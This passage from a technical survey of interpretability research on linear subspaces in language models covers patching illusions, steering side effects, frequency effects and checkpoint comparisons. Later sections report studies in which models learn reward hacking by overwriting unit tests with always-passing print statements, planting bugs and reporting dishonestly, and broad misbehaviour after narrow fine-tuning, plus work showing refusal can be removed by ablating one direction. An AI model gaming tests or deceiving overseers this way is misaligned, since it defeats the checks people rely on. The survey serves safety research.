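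Patching either of the first two units alone has no effect, because the output does not depend on the first and the second is 0 in both runs. When we patch along the diagonal, the difference in the first unit moves the second away from 0, which changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit causally disconnected and the second dormant.

They expect illusory directions in any MLP that lies between two components that pass a concept through the residual stream. The MLP's hidden layer has thousands of disconnected dimensions, and some of them vary with the concept because the MLP's input does. The hidden layer also has directions that can write almost any vector into the residual stream. Combining a disconnected direction that varies with the concept and a direction that writes to the residual stream gives an illusory direction. In one test, they replaced an MLP's weights with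 random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect than before.

### Detecting the illusion

For a direction in an MLP's hidden layer, Makelov and colleagues separate the disconnected part, which the output matrix maps to zero, from the remainder. They then run two tests:

1. Patch along the remainder alone. If the effect stays about the same, this is evidence against the illusion. If it mostly disappears, the original effect depended on the disconnected part.
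2. Project the examples onto both parts. In an illusion, the examples vary much more along the disconnected part than along the remainder.

Makelov and colleagues applied these tests to GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John that Huang and Hahn also used, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Earlier work had traced how the model passes on information about which name comes first and found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one direction for this information in that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

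The experiment measured the output difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. A 100% decrease means the model no longer prefers the correct name on average.

| What they patched | Decrease in output difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
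| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction seems to control almost half of the model's preference, but patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. Removing the direction's disconnected part also removed most of its effect. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect after its disconnected part was removed. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so the disconnected part there was defined as whatever the three attention heads known to use this information could not read. The residual stream direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention from one name to the other, compared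 with about 0.04 for random directions.

The illusion also affects research on where models store facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions along which patching changed the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", and again the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. They show that such a patch is nearly equivalent to a small edit of the MLP's weights. This would explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that facts can be edited in layers that do not seem to store them.

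Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, because earlier components can affect later computation at a token position only by writing to the stream there. Huang and Hahn followed this advice in their tests of neighbour distance minimisation. They also argue that their method is unlikely to produce illusory subspaces because it looks for subspaces that vary independently rather than ones with large effects. In the small network, the value along the diagonal determines the third unit, so a method that looks for independence would not separate the two.

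### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the first test can reject a correct direction. In the small network, the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is obviously correct. It splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with the remainder keeps only 20% of the effect.

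This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its length of 0.45. The patching formula requires directions of length 1, and when rescaled to that length, the remainder keeps 100% of the effect. But so does the remainder of the illusory diagonal. The network has a single output, so only one line in the hidden space affects it, and every remainder lies on that line. The test therefore cannot distinguish a correct direction from an illusory one in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

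Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction has much effect. It flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. The output difference can fall by about 50% without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the correct answer drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by noting that several components often contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size could together change the answer. Another objection is that, in the experiments on facts, each direction was fitted to and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it only had to learn to return one answer. This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't apply to the experiments on names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

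The two groups' measurements are nearly the same, and their deeper disagreement is about interpretation. In Wu and colleagues' own search, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% of the time in the MLP. Wu and colleagues say that a well-supported example of the effect would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion", because the patch would reveal something the network can do. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

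Changing the MLP direction can change the output, at least to some degree. For an audit, it helps to separate this from the claim that the model normally gets its answer through that direction, which is poorly supported. The experiment with random weights is the best reason for doubt, because a direction that also exists in a random MLP is little evidence of what the MLP learned in training.

### How training inflates a learned effect

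The MLP case is extreme, but learned directions often have a larger effect than the activation that contains them. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz investigated whether this excess comes from the model or from how DAS is trained.

Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the output difference with respect to the activation. If the changes are small, patching along a unit vector d changes the output by (w·d)(d·Δ), while patching the whole activation changes it by w·Δ. The effects of patching along each direction in an orthonormal basis add up to w·Δ. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

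In the small network, patching the third unit changes the output by x′ − x, and so does patching the diagonal. Patching the other diagonal, (1, −1, 0)/√2, changes it by −(x′ − x). These three effects sum to exactly x′ − x, the effect of patching everything.

The largest possible effect of patching along one direction is ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖), reached when that direction lies halfway between w and Δ. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation changes the output by 1, and so does patching along (1, 0), the direction in which the activation changed. Patching along the halfway direction changes the output by 1.21, because it leaves out a perpendicular direction whose effect is −0.21. An objective that rewards larger effects will therefore move the direction away from Δ, the change it is supposed to represent.

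DAS is usually trained with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability of the source run's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first used the final activation, where patching the whole activation reproduces the source run's output exactly. With cross-entropy, DAS found a direction with a larger effect than patching the whole activation in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where such a direction existed. The median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model. When they started from the same directions but trained with a squared error that targeted the model's own effect, the result was within a median of 3% of that effect. This is strong evidence that the objective causes most of the excess. The excess remained on new examples of the same kind, so it is not ordinary overfitting.

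In six small models, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small. The difference was larger for a film review in Qwen2.5 0.5B, where patching the whole activation at the word "cherished" in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the entire review, while patching the DAS direction had 86%. Holding the model's attention weights fixed removed 89% of the DAS effect, so the learned direction had worked mainly by changing how much later tokens attended to that word.

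Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with whole-activation patching:

1. Patch the whole activation at the same site and estimate the effect with a confidence interval. Inside the network, also measure what the site adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this value. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
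3. If patching the whole activation has no clear effect, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also suggest repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five model runs per test pair, so there is little reason to leave it out.

The comparison measures only the size of an effect, so it can't establish that a direction is right. The illusory diagonal in the small network passes because it has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. The residual stream direction in GPT-2 fails because its effect is larger than the whole stream's (140.7% against 123.6%), although Makelov and colleagues' other tests support it. The study covers only patching in models without post-training, so its numbers may not apply to steering or ablation. The effect of an untrained difference in means was usually close to that of the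 whole activation, which makes the difference in means a useful check on a learned direction.

### Good controls in a study of language subspaces

Punglia and colleagues tested a proposal that removing language information from a model's middle layers improves its mathematical reasoning. They derived one language subspace from the average activation in each language and another from differences between translations of the same problem. Their study is a good example of how to use controls because it compares each of these subspaces with the directions of greatest overall variance, found without language labels, and with random directions.

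They removed ten dimensions and used two kinds of probe to test whether the language could still be identified. A frozen probe is trained on the original activations and tested on the edited ones, while a retrained probe is trained and tested on edited activations. The table gives the frozen probe's accuracy, where chance is about 9%.

| Model | Language averages | Translation differences | Greatest variance | Random |
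|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1 9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% |

In three of the models, removing the directions of greatest variance (third column) disrupted the probe about as much as removing the language subspaces did, so the disruption is not good evidence that the subspaces are specific to language. The random control alone would not have revealed this. The retrained probes still identified the language almost perfectly, so the edit had broken the old probe without removing the information.

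The ten-dimensional edit raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%, but it also reduced the share of answers in the language of the question from 99.8% to 80.6%. The accuracy gain might therefore have come only from the model switching to a language in which it finds mathematics easier.

To test this explanation, they left the activations alone and changed the prompt. They kept the question in its original language but put the worked examples and the cue for the answer in English or Chinese. Averaged over nine other languages, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 1.8 points with English and 3.4 with Chinese, but the model answered in the original language much less often. A change of language can therefore produce a gain of this size without intervening on a subspace. On GLM-Z1, they kept the English examples but added an instruction to answer in the original language. Accuracy was 74.6%,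 compared with 70.8% for the prompt entirely in the original language, and the model answered in the right language no less often.

The study's behavioural results are less well supported than its probe results. Only 3 of the 37 edits raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language. None of the 37 used a random or high-variance subspace, so it is unclear whether the small gain from the best edit has anything to do with language.

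### Side effects and excessive strength

The language study shows why a researcher should decide in advance what an intervention should leave unchanged. This should include one unrelated ability and at least one closely related concept, since related concepts are the most likely to share directions with the target. When the target is suspicion of being tested, the related concept might again be fiction. If steering also makes the model describe ordinary office emails as stories, the subspace does not represent suspicion alone.

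A weaker edit can do more damage than a stronger one. In Qwen2.5, removing one language dimension at the reference strength kept 99.3% of answers in the right language, while the ten-dimensional edit at half that strength kept only 80.6%. The number of dimensions probably mattered more than strength here, because a larger subspace is more likely to contain directions that the model needs for something else.

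Very strong interventions can produce activations that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. In the example with class averages (0, 1) and (2, 1), adding 15 times the difference in means moves the first average to (30, 1), which is 28 standard deviations beyond the second. The model's behavior at that point is weak evidence of how it normally handles the concept.

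Patching can also produce unnatural activations, even though it uses only natural values. Suppose all of a class's activations lie within a distance r of their average, and measure coordinates from that average. Taking the first coordinate from a point at (r, 0) and the second from a point at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the average and therefore outside the class. Grant and colleagues measured such shifts for difference-in-means patching, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and DAS, and found that in all three, the edited activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

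Such a shift is harmless if later layers do not respond to it, but it is a problem if it activates a hidden pathway, which may give the expected answer for the wrong reason or change behaviour that the test does not cover. A shift that is harmless for a claim about the output can still be harmful for a claim about an intermediate layer. Grant and colleagues reduced the shifts by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this did not lower the accuracy of the swaps.

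Limiting the length of the edit does not solve the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a patch along a learned direction can activate pathways that a patch of the whole activation does not, even though it is never longer. For steering, a sensible procedure is to record the natural range of values along the direction, test several strengths inside and outside that range, and report the side effects at each strength. If the behaviour changes only outside the range, the result shows that steering can change the behaviour, but not what the subspace normally does.

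### What each combination of results permits

The table covers cases where a probe can read the concept from the subspace. "Effect" means a change in the predicted direction that is clearly larger than the change from random and high-variance subspaces of the same size. Steering results count only within the natural range, except where noted in the table.

| Ablation | Patching | Steering | Permitted conclusion |
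|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | No effect | No effect | The concept is readable here, but there is no evidence that the model uses this subspace for the behaviour. It may use a copy elsewhere. |
| No effect | No effect | Effect | The subspace can control the behaviour. There is no evidence that it normally does. |
| No effect | No effect | Effect only outside the natural range | An extreme activation can change the behaviour. This says almost nothing about normal use. |
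| Effect | No effect | Either | The behaviour needs something in the subspace, but perhaps not the value of this concept. |
| No effect | Effect, and the whole activation also has one | Either | The model probably responds to this value but can manage without it, using copies or backup components. In an MLP, first rule out the illusion. |
| Either | Effect, but the whole activation has none | Either | The direction can change the output. This is not evidence that the model uses the site, and the effect may be an illusion. |
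| Effect | Effect larger than that of the whole activation, which also has one | Either | The site matters for the behaviour. The whole activation's effect shows how much, and the excess probably comes from how the direction was chosen. |
| Effect | Effect no larger than that of the whole activation, and not dependent on a disconnected part | Either | The model uses information in this subspace for the behaviour, on inputs like those tested. |
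| Effect | As in the row above | Effect, with related concepts unchanged | The model uses the subspace, and steering can control the behaviour fairly selectively. |
| Effect | Effect | Effect, but related concepts change too | The subspace affects the behaviour, but the results do not show that this concept is responsible. |

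## How training data and reinforcement learning shape the subspaces

The tests so far concern a single set of weights. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change those weights, so a direction that worked in one checkpoint may have moved, stopped activating or stopped affecting the output in the next. Knowing why pretraining produces linear structure helps to tell these cases apart.

### Constant offsets from word counts

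The oldest explanation applies to static word embeddings. Suppose each word has a vector w, each context word has a vector c, and training makes w·c equal to log P(c | w) plus a term that depends only on c. P(c | w) is the probability that c appears near w. The table gives invented values of P(c | w).

| Context word | Near "king" | Near "queen" | Near "man" | Near "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
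| he | 4% | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| she | 1% | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| crown | 2% | 2% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Subtracting the equation for "queen" from the one for "king" cancels the term for c and leaves

(w_king − w_queen)·c = log [P(c | king) / P(c | queen)].

The ratio is 4 for "he", 1/4 for "she" and 1 for "crown", so the offset from "queen" to "king" has dot products of 1.39, −1.39 and 0 with the three context vectors. "Man" and "woman" have different probabilities but the same ratios, so the offset from "woman" to "man" has the same dot products. If the context vectors span the space, only one vector has these dot products, so the two offsets must be equal. For example, if the context vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), both offsets are (1.39, 0).

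This condition is strict because the ratios have to match for every context word. "King" and "queen" also differ in texts about chess, where "man" and "woman" do not, so real offsets are only roughly equal. The ratios also have to be estimated from enough text. If occurrences are independent, a count of n has a typical relative error of 1/√n, which is 22% for two words that appear together 20 times and 3% for two that do so 1,000 times. Relations between rare words should therefore have less consistent offsets.

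A similar argument applies to language models, even though they are not tables of counts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Jiang and colleagues that matching log-odds encourage linear structure in language models, and that gradient descent favours it even when the log-odds do not match.

### How often a fact must appear

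Merullo and colleagues measured the effect of frequency on 24 factual relations, such as a country's largest city or a musician's instrument. For each relation, they took the activation s of the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer and approximated the final activation before the answer as Ws + b. The matrix W is a Jacobian averaged over eight examples and then rescaled, so it resembles the matrix behind the J-lens. Their main score, causality, is how often using this map to edit s changes the model's answer to the one for another subject, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar".

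They ran this at eight checkpoints of OLMo 7B and OLMo 1B, whose training batches are public, and on the fully trained GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. For the OLMo models, they counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. Causality had a 0.82 correlation with this count, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the object's. Average causality passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. The stage of training made little difference. Relations that had passed the threshold after 41 billion of the 2 trillion training tokens were very likely to be linear already.

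The larger models needed fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The study also shows only a correlation, since nobody added or removed facts from the training data, and frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. Some relations were linear even below the threshold.

A model can recall a fact without having a linear map for it. Given a few examples, OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the linear map's causality score was only 44%. These stars and their constellations appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average.

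Merullo and colleagues also tried the reverse inference, from the representation to the training data. They trained a random forest, a standard regression method, to predict how often a term such as "The Beatles" appeared in the pretraining data. With causality and related scores as inputs, its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time on relations left out of its training. The language model's confidence and accuracy were almost useless as predictors. When they fitted the regression on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, 65% of predictions were within a factor of ten, compared with 31% for always predicting the average.

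The regression could give a rough idea of what an undisclosed training set contains, but its individual predictions are unreliable. For example, "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, but the regression predicted 5,826 occurrences when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. Predicting how often a subject and object appear together was harder, with results close to guessing the average in most settings.

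### A few dimensions that resemble human ratings

Pretraining text also ties concepts to each other. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) built directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, in the input embeddings of three Gemma 3 models. Each direction was the average difference over ten pairs of antonyms. They projected 301 words onto every direction and compared the results with a survey in which 1,750 people rated the words on the same scales.

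The projections correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Three principal components explained 40–55% of the variance across the 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales were unrelated. In both the models and the survey, one component separated good from bad and another separated active from calm. The remaining component ran from weak to strong in the survey but from bland to vibrant in the models. The result does not mean that word meanings fit into three dimensions, because roughly half the variance lies outside these components and the 28 scales are a small selection.

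Because the scales overlap, steering a word along one can also change how the model rates it on another. Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's embedding along one scale by 35% of its length, then asked the model to place the word on a different scale. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind. The side effect was roughly proportional to the cosine between the two directions, and it averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model. This proportionality follows from the geometry, since a step of 0.35 along one direction moves the reading along another, with a cosine of 0.3, by about 0.1.

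Whitening the embeddings, as Park and colleagues did, is one way to reduce the overlap. In this study, whitening also reduced the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%, so some of the overlap reflects how people use the words. Before steering a trait, it makes sense to list the traits whose directions have the highest cosine similarity with its direction and test whether steering changes them too. This evidence comes from input embeddings, and the angles between directions could differ in later layers.

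### Comparing a direction across checkpoints

Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so the coordinates of the new checkpoint usually stay close enough to the old ones for a direct comparison. Two models trained from separate random starts have unrelated coordinates, and a cosine between their directions means nothing. Between checkpoints of one model, three things can change:

| Change | Measurement | Common mistake |
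|---|---|---|
| The direction moves | Fit the direction separately at each checkpoint, using the same texts and site, and compute the cosine | Treating noise in the estimates as movement |
| Its activity changes | Project both checkpoints' activations onto one fixed direction | Letting each checkpoint read different text |
| Its link to behaviour changes | Apply the same steering, ablation or patch at both checkpoints and compare the change in output | Using a strength that is natural for one checkpoint and extreme for the other |

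Two k-dimensional subspaces can be compared using the average squared cosine, ‖UᵀV‖²/k, in place of the cosine. U and V each have k perpendicular unit columns that span one of the subspaces. The measure is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for random ones in a d-dimensional space.

Noise alone can make a direction appear to move between checkpoints. Suppose two estimates each equal the same true direction, with length 1, plus independent noise of length 0.5. In many dimensions, each noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the true direction and to the other noise vector, so the cosine between the estimates is about 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A researcher should also fit the direction on two separate samples at the *same* checkpoint and use that cosine as the baseline.

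A concept's direction can also change while its cosine with the old direction stays high. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees, and the part perpendicular to the old direction is 14% of the length. Larger rotations can be mistaken for a drop in activity. If the direction turns by 60 degrees, a probe along the old direction reads half of what it did before, even if the concept is equally active.

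Fine-tuning can change how a direction affects behaviour without changing anything a probe measures. Suppose a later layer multiplies the reading along a direction by 2 and adds the result to the score for some behaviour. If fine-tuning reduces this factor to 0, the layer stops adding the reading to the score, but the direction and its readings do not change.

### Reward hacking with nearly unchanged concept directions

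In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tracked reward hacking through training in two small open models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B.

The models solved medium and hard programming problems. They received a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing all the tests. In the hacking condition, they could also overwrite the test function, although no prompt suggested it. Training went through three phases in all five random seeds for both models. For about 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own code usually failed the new tests. They then went back to ordinary solutions. After about 25 steps, they replaced the tests with print statements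 that always passed, and this became their main strategy.

Models seem to return to hacking because they earn too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding honest solutions, while Llama, which solved fewer problems, still went back to rewriting tests. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, both models hacked earlier under a lower limit.

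To see how training affected the model's internal representations, they computed difference-in-means directions for shortcuts, deception and evaluation awareness. Each direction came from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming and classified all 20 held-out pairs correctly. They fitted the directions separately on the original model, a model trained without access to the tests, and a model that had learned to hack. In both trained models, each direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the corresponding direction in the original model.

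Activity along the shortcut direction rose with the hacking rate in the run with access to the tests and stayed level in the run without access. This rise is not a general drift in the activations, because directions for verbosity, formality and code style separated hacked from honest answers with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.57, compared with 0.97 for the shortcut direction.

The high cosines are less surprising given that Wu and Tang fitted the directions on the same general sentences every time, which would not have revealed a new direction specific to rewriting tests. The rise in activity could come from changes in how the models represent text or from changes in the answers they wrote. Any version of the model might represent a print statement in place of a test as a shortcut. Running the hacked answers through the original model would separate these two effects.

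Wu and Tang then used the shortcut score during training. One version of their method subtracts α·max(z, 0) from each answer's reward, where z is how many standard deviations the answer's shortcut score is above the average for the same problem. Answers below the average get no bonus, so lowering their scores further doesn't increase the reward. They report that this suppressed hacking more reliably than removing the direction while the model generated its answers. Penalizing the score also favors hacks that the shortcut direction doesn't detect, which makes the score less reliable as an independent check after training.

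### Weight updates that turn while concepts stay put

Results from a study of weights seem at first to conflict with this. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. At steps 20 and 80, they subtracted the original weights from the current ones and computed the update's main output direction, the one along which it changes a layer's output most. They then compared the two directions.

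In a clean run, the cosine between the two was around 0.8 in nearly all types of weight matrix. In a hacking run, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and below 0.1 in some individual layers. Under ordinary training, the model used the loophole to reach a reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the comparison covers the period in which it learned to hack.

This is consistent with Wu and Tang's result, because the direction of an update can turn without changing the direction of a concept. The main part of an update can be written as σuvᵀ, which adds σu(v·h) to the layer's output for an activation h. The vector v determines which activations the update affects, and u determines the direction in which it shifts the output. If a concept shifts activations by Δ, the update changes that shift by σu(v·Δ). When v is perpendicular to Δ, this change is zero, so the concept's direction stays the same however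 much u turns.

A small example reproduces both findings. Let the concept's direction be Δ = (1, 0, 0), with v = (0, 0, 1) and σ = 0.5, and let the original layer pass activations on unchanged. The update's main direction u turns by 90 degrees, from (0, 1, 0) at step 20 to (1, 0, 0) at step 80, while the concept's direction stays at (1, 0, 0). A programming problem with the activation (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.5, 1) at step 20 and (0.5, 0, 1) at step 80. Its component along the concept's direction rises from 0 to 0.5, so training has made the concept more active on these problems. A very small update can also turn completely and still barely rotate any concept.

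*The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) explains why the input side of a weight update follows the model's activations, whatever the training objective. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of terms δaᵀ, where a is an input activation and δ is the error signal at the output. Ruscio and Thompson compared 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from four families. In the matrices that compute attention queries and keys, the 50 main activation directions held 2.08 times the share of the update expected by chance. Updates from late pretraining showed the same pattern, so finding it does not identify what post-training was for.

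Deng and colleagues measured the output side, which depends on the error signal. Their result could therefore reflect the reward, but anything else that changes the error signal could also make the update change direction. They call the study preliminary.

They also restricted each gradient to a few directions from a short period of clean supervised training. With five directions, the true reward, measured without the loophole, was 0.529 after two passes through the data, while in ordinary training it fell to zero. They did not test a random subspace of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the choice of directions and how much from restricting the update at all.

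### What post-training adds to the J-space

Post-training also changes which concepts are active while a model reads. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a base model and its post-trained version. In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, and the pain is gone. Partway through that sentence, the lens gave "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the post-trained model. With a standard dose of 1,000 mg, it gave "safely" and "safe". For the base model, it gave "pain", "now" and "feels" at both doses.

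A similar change appeared in nine prompts where the user mentions a bereavement while asking for practical help. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked at the top in both the base and post-trained models once the answer began. In the post-trained model, these words more often ranked high while the model was still processing the user's message. The base model has the same concepts but activates them later, so the difference is in when they become active. Gurnee and colleagues describe this change as the J-space taking on the point of view of the Assistant, the character that post-training teaches the model to play.

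The post-trained model also activates concepts about its own output. When it played another character, "fictional" or "disclaimer" often ranked high at the start of its turn, which never happened in the base model. When Gurnee and colleagues started its answer for it by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, "BUT" became prominent, yet the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases.

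In another test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence. The concept still nearly always appeared in the readout. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, compared with 17% in the base model. The researchers tentatively interpret these words as the model registering its failure, but the instruction alone might produce them. All these tests use short lists of words chosen for the purpose, and some use only a few prompts.

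If models reason with concepts they could put into words, training what a model *would* say about a situation might change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with counterfactual reflection training:

1. Take ten thousand tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, let the model begin each one, and stop it at a random turn.
2. Add a question that asks the model to reflect, such as whether there are principles it should be considering.
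3. Have the model write a reflection with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave.
4. Remove the principles and fine-tune the model to produce the reflection alone.

The model became more honest after fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning never trained its actions and the evaluations never asked it to reflect. In 27 cases where an agent had planted a software bug and then had to report on its work, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

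Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active in the J-space. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 of these words raised the trained model's score on the planted bugs from 0.07 to 0.22 and left the untrained model's at 0.25. The untrained model didn't get worse, so the ablation does not simply make models dishonest. This is good evidence that the new activity caused most of the improvement. The role-play result is weaker because removing 63 vectors raised both models' scores, from 0.05 to 0.23 for the trained model and from 0.38 to 0.48 for the untrained one.

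### Partisan structure that survives post-training

Training can also make a behaviour rarer while the information behind it stays readable in the model's activations. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B with a probe that distinguishes tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democratic members. The probe reached an AUC of 0.935 on the post-trained model's activations, so post-training had not removed the information.

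Tam then gave both versions of the model 84 openings, such as "Medicare for All would". The base model often continued in a partisan voice, while the post-trained model listed arguments from several sides. Projections onto the probe's direction ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the post-trained model, a range less than a quarter as wide.

To test whether the partisan geometry affects behaviour, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder on the tweets and steered the base and post-trained models along some of its features. Steering along a feature for attacks on Joe Biden made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the post-trained model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that post-training left the geometry intact but stopped it from affecting the output.

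The study lacks a measurement needed to support the first half of this conclusion. Tam trained the probe only on the post-trained model, so it is unknown whether the base model's own partisan direction is the same. Tam notes that, for this reason, the base model's scores may not measure partisanship. Steering shifted the partisan score equally in both models, but this is not evidence of shared structure, because adding the same vector always changes a fixed projection by the same amount.

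For the second half, the results are consistent with a weaker link, at least for the entries and strengths that Tam tried. "Cut" is too strong here too, because earlier work that Tam cites reversed the post-trained model's stance by amplifying the full partisan direction.

The scores also illustrate the problem of purity. The post-trained model's average score was 0.17, on the Republican side, though its answers were balanced. The entry that contributed most responded to numbered lists and formal citations, which Republicans used more often in the tweets. An auditor who relied only on the average would have reported a political bias that mostly reflected formatting and the probe's training data.

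### The dispute over a safety subspace

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning, such as Safe LoRA (Hsu and colleagues), assume that safety has its own subspace of weight changes. These methods subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's, take the main directions of the difference, and use them to constrain later fine-tuning.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture, and ran four experiments:

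- They kept only the part of each update inside the supposed safety subspace. This part made mathematics training more effective than random directions did, but it made harmful training more effective too.
- They removed the subspace from the update for the mixture, in which 20% of the examples were harmful. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together.
- They compared the main directions of the updates with each other. The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most, although one would expect the largest overlap between harmful training and alignment, which change safety in opposite directions.
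- They compared the main directions of activations for mathematics prompts and two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics.

The first two experiments are strong evidence against this kind of defence because they measure behaviour and include random subspaces. *Any* training seems to have a large effect along the main directions of an alignment update.

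The activation experiment supports much less, because overlap between main directions cannot show that safety is "not linearly separable", the conclusion Ponkshe and colleagues draw. Suppose two sets of prompts vary along the same 100 directions, which account for 99% of the activations' squared length, and differ only by a constant shift along one more direction. The two sets' main directions overlap completely, but a linear probe can separate the sets perfectly.

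Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction from the activations largely stopped refusals, although refusing is only one part of safety. This result is compatible with the findings on weight updates, because a model can have a direction that controls refusal even if the weight changes that make it safer or more harmful are not confined to a subspace of their own. Someone who wants to monitor or change refusal can still look for a direction in the activations, but filtering weight updates through an "alignment subspace" is unlikely to remove harm selectively.

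### Shared directions in emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model praised dictators and recommended crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts requested the same code as teaching material about security, so the insecure code alone did not cause it.

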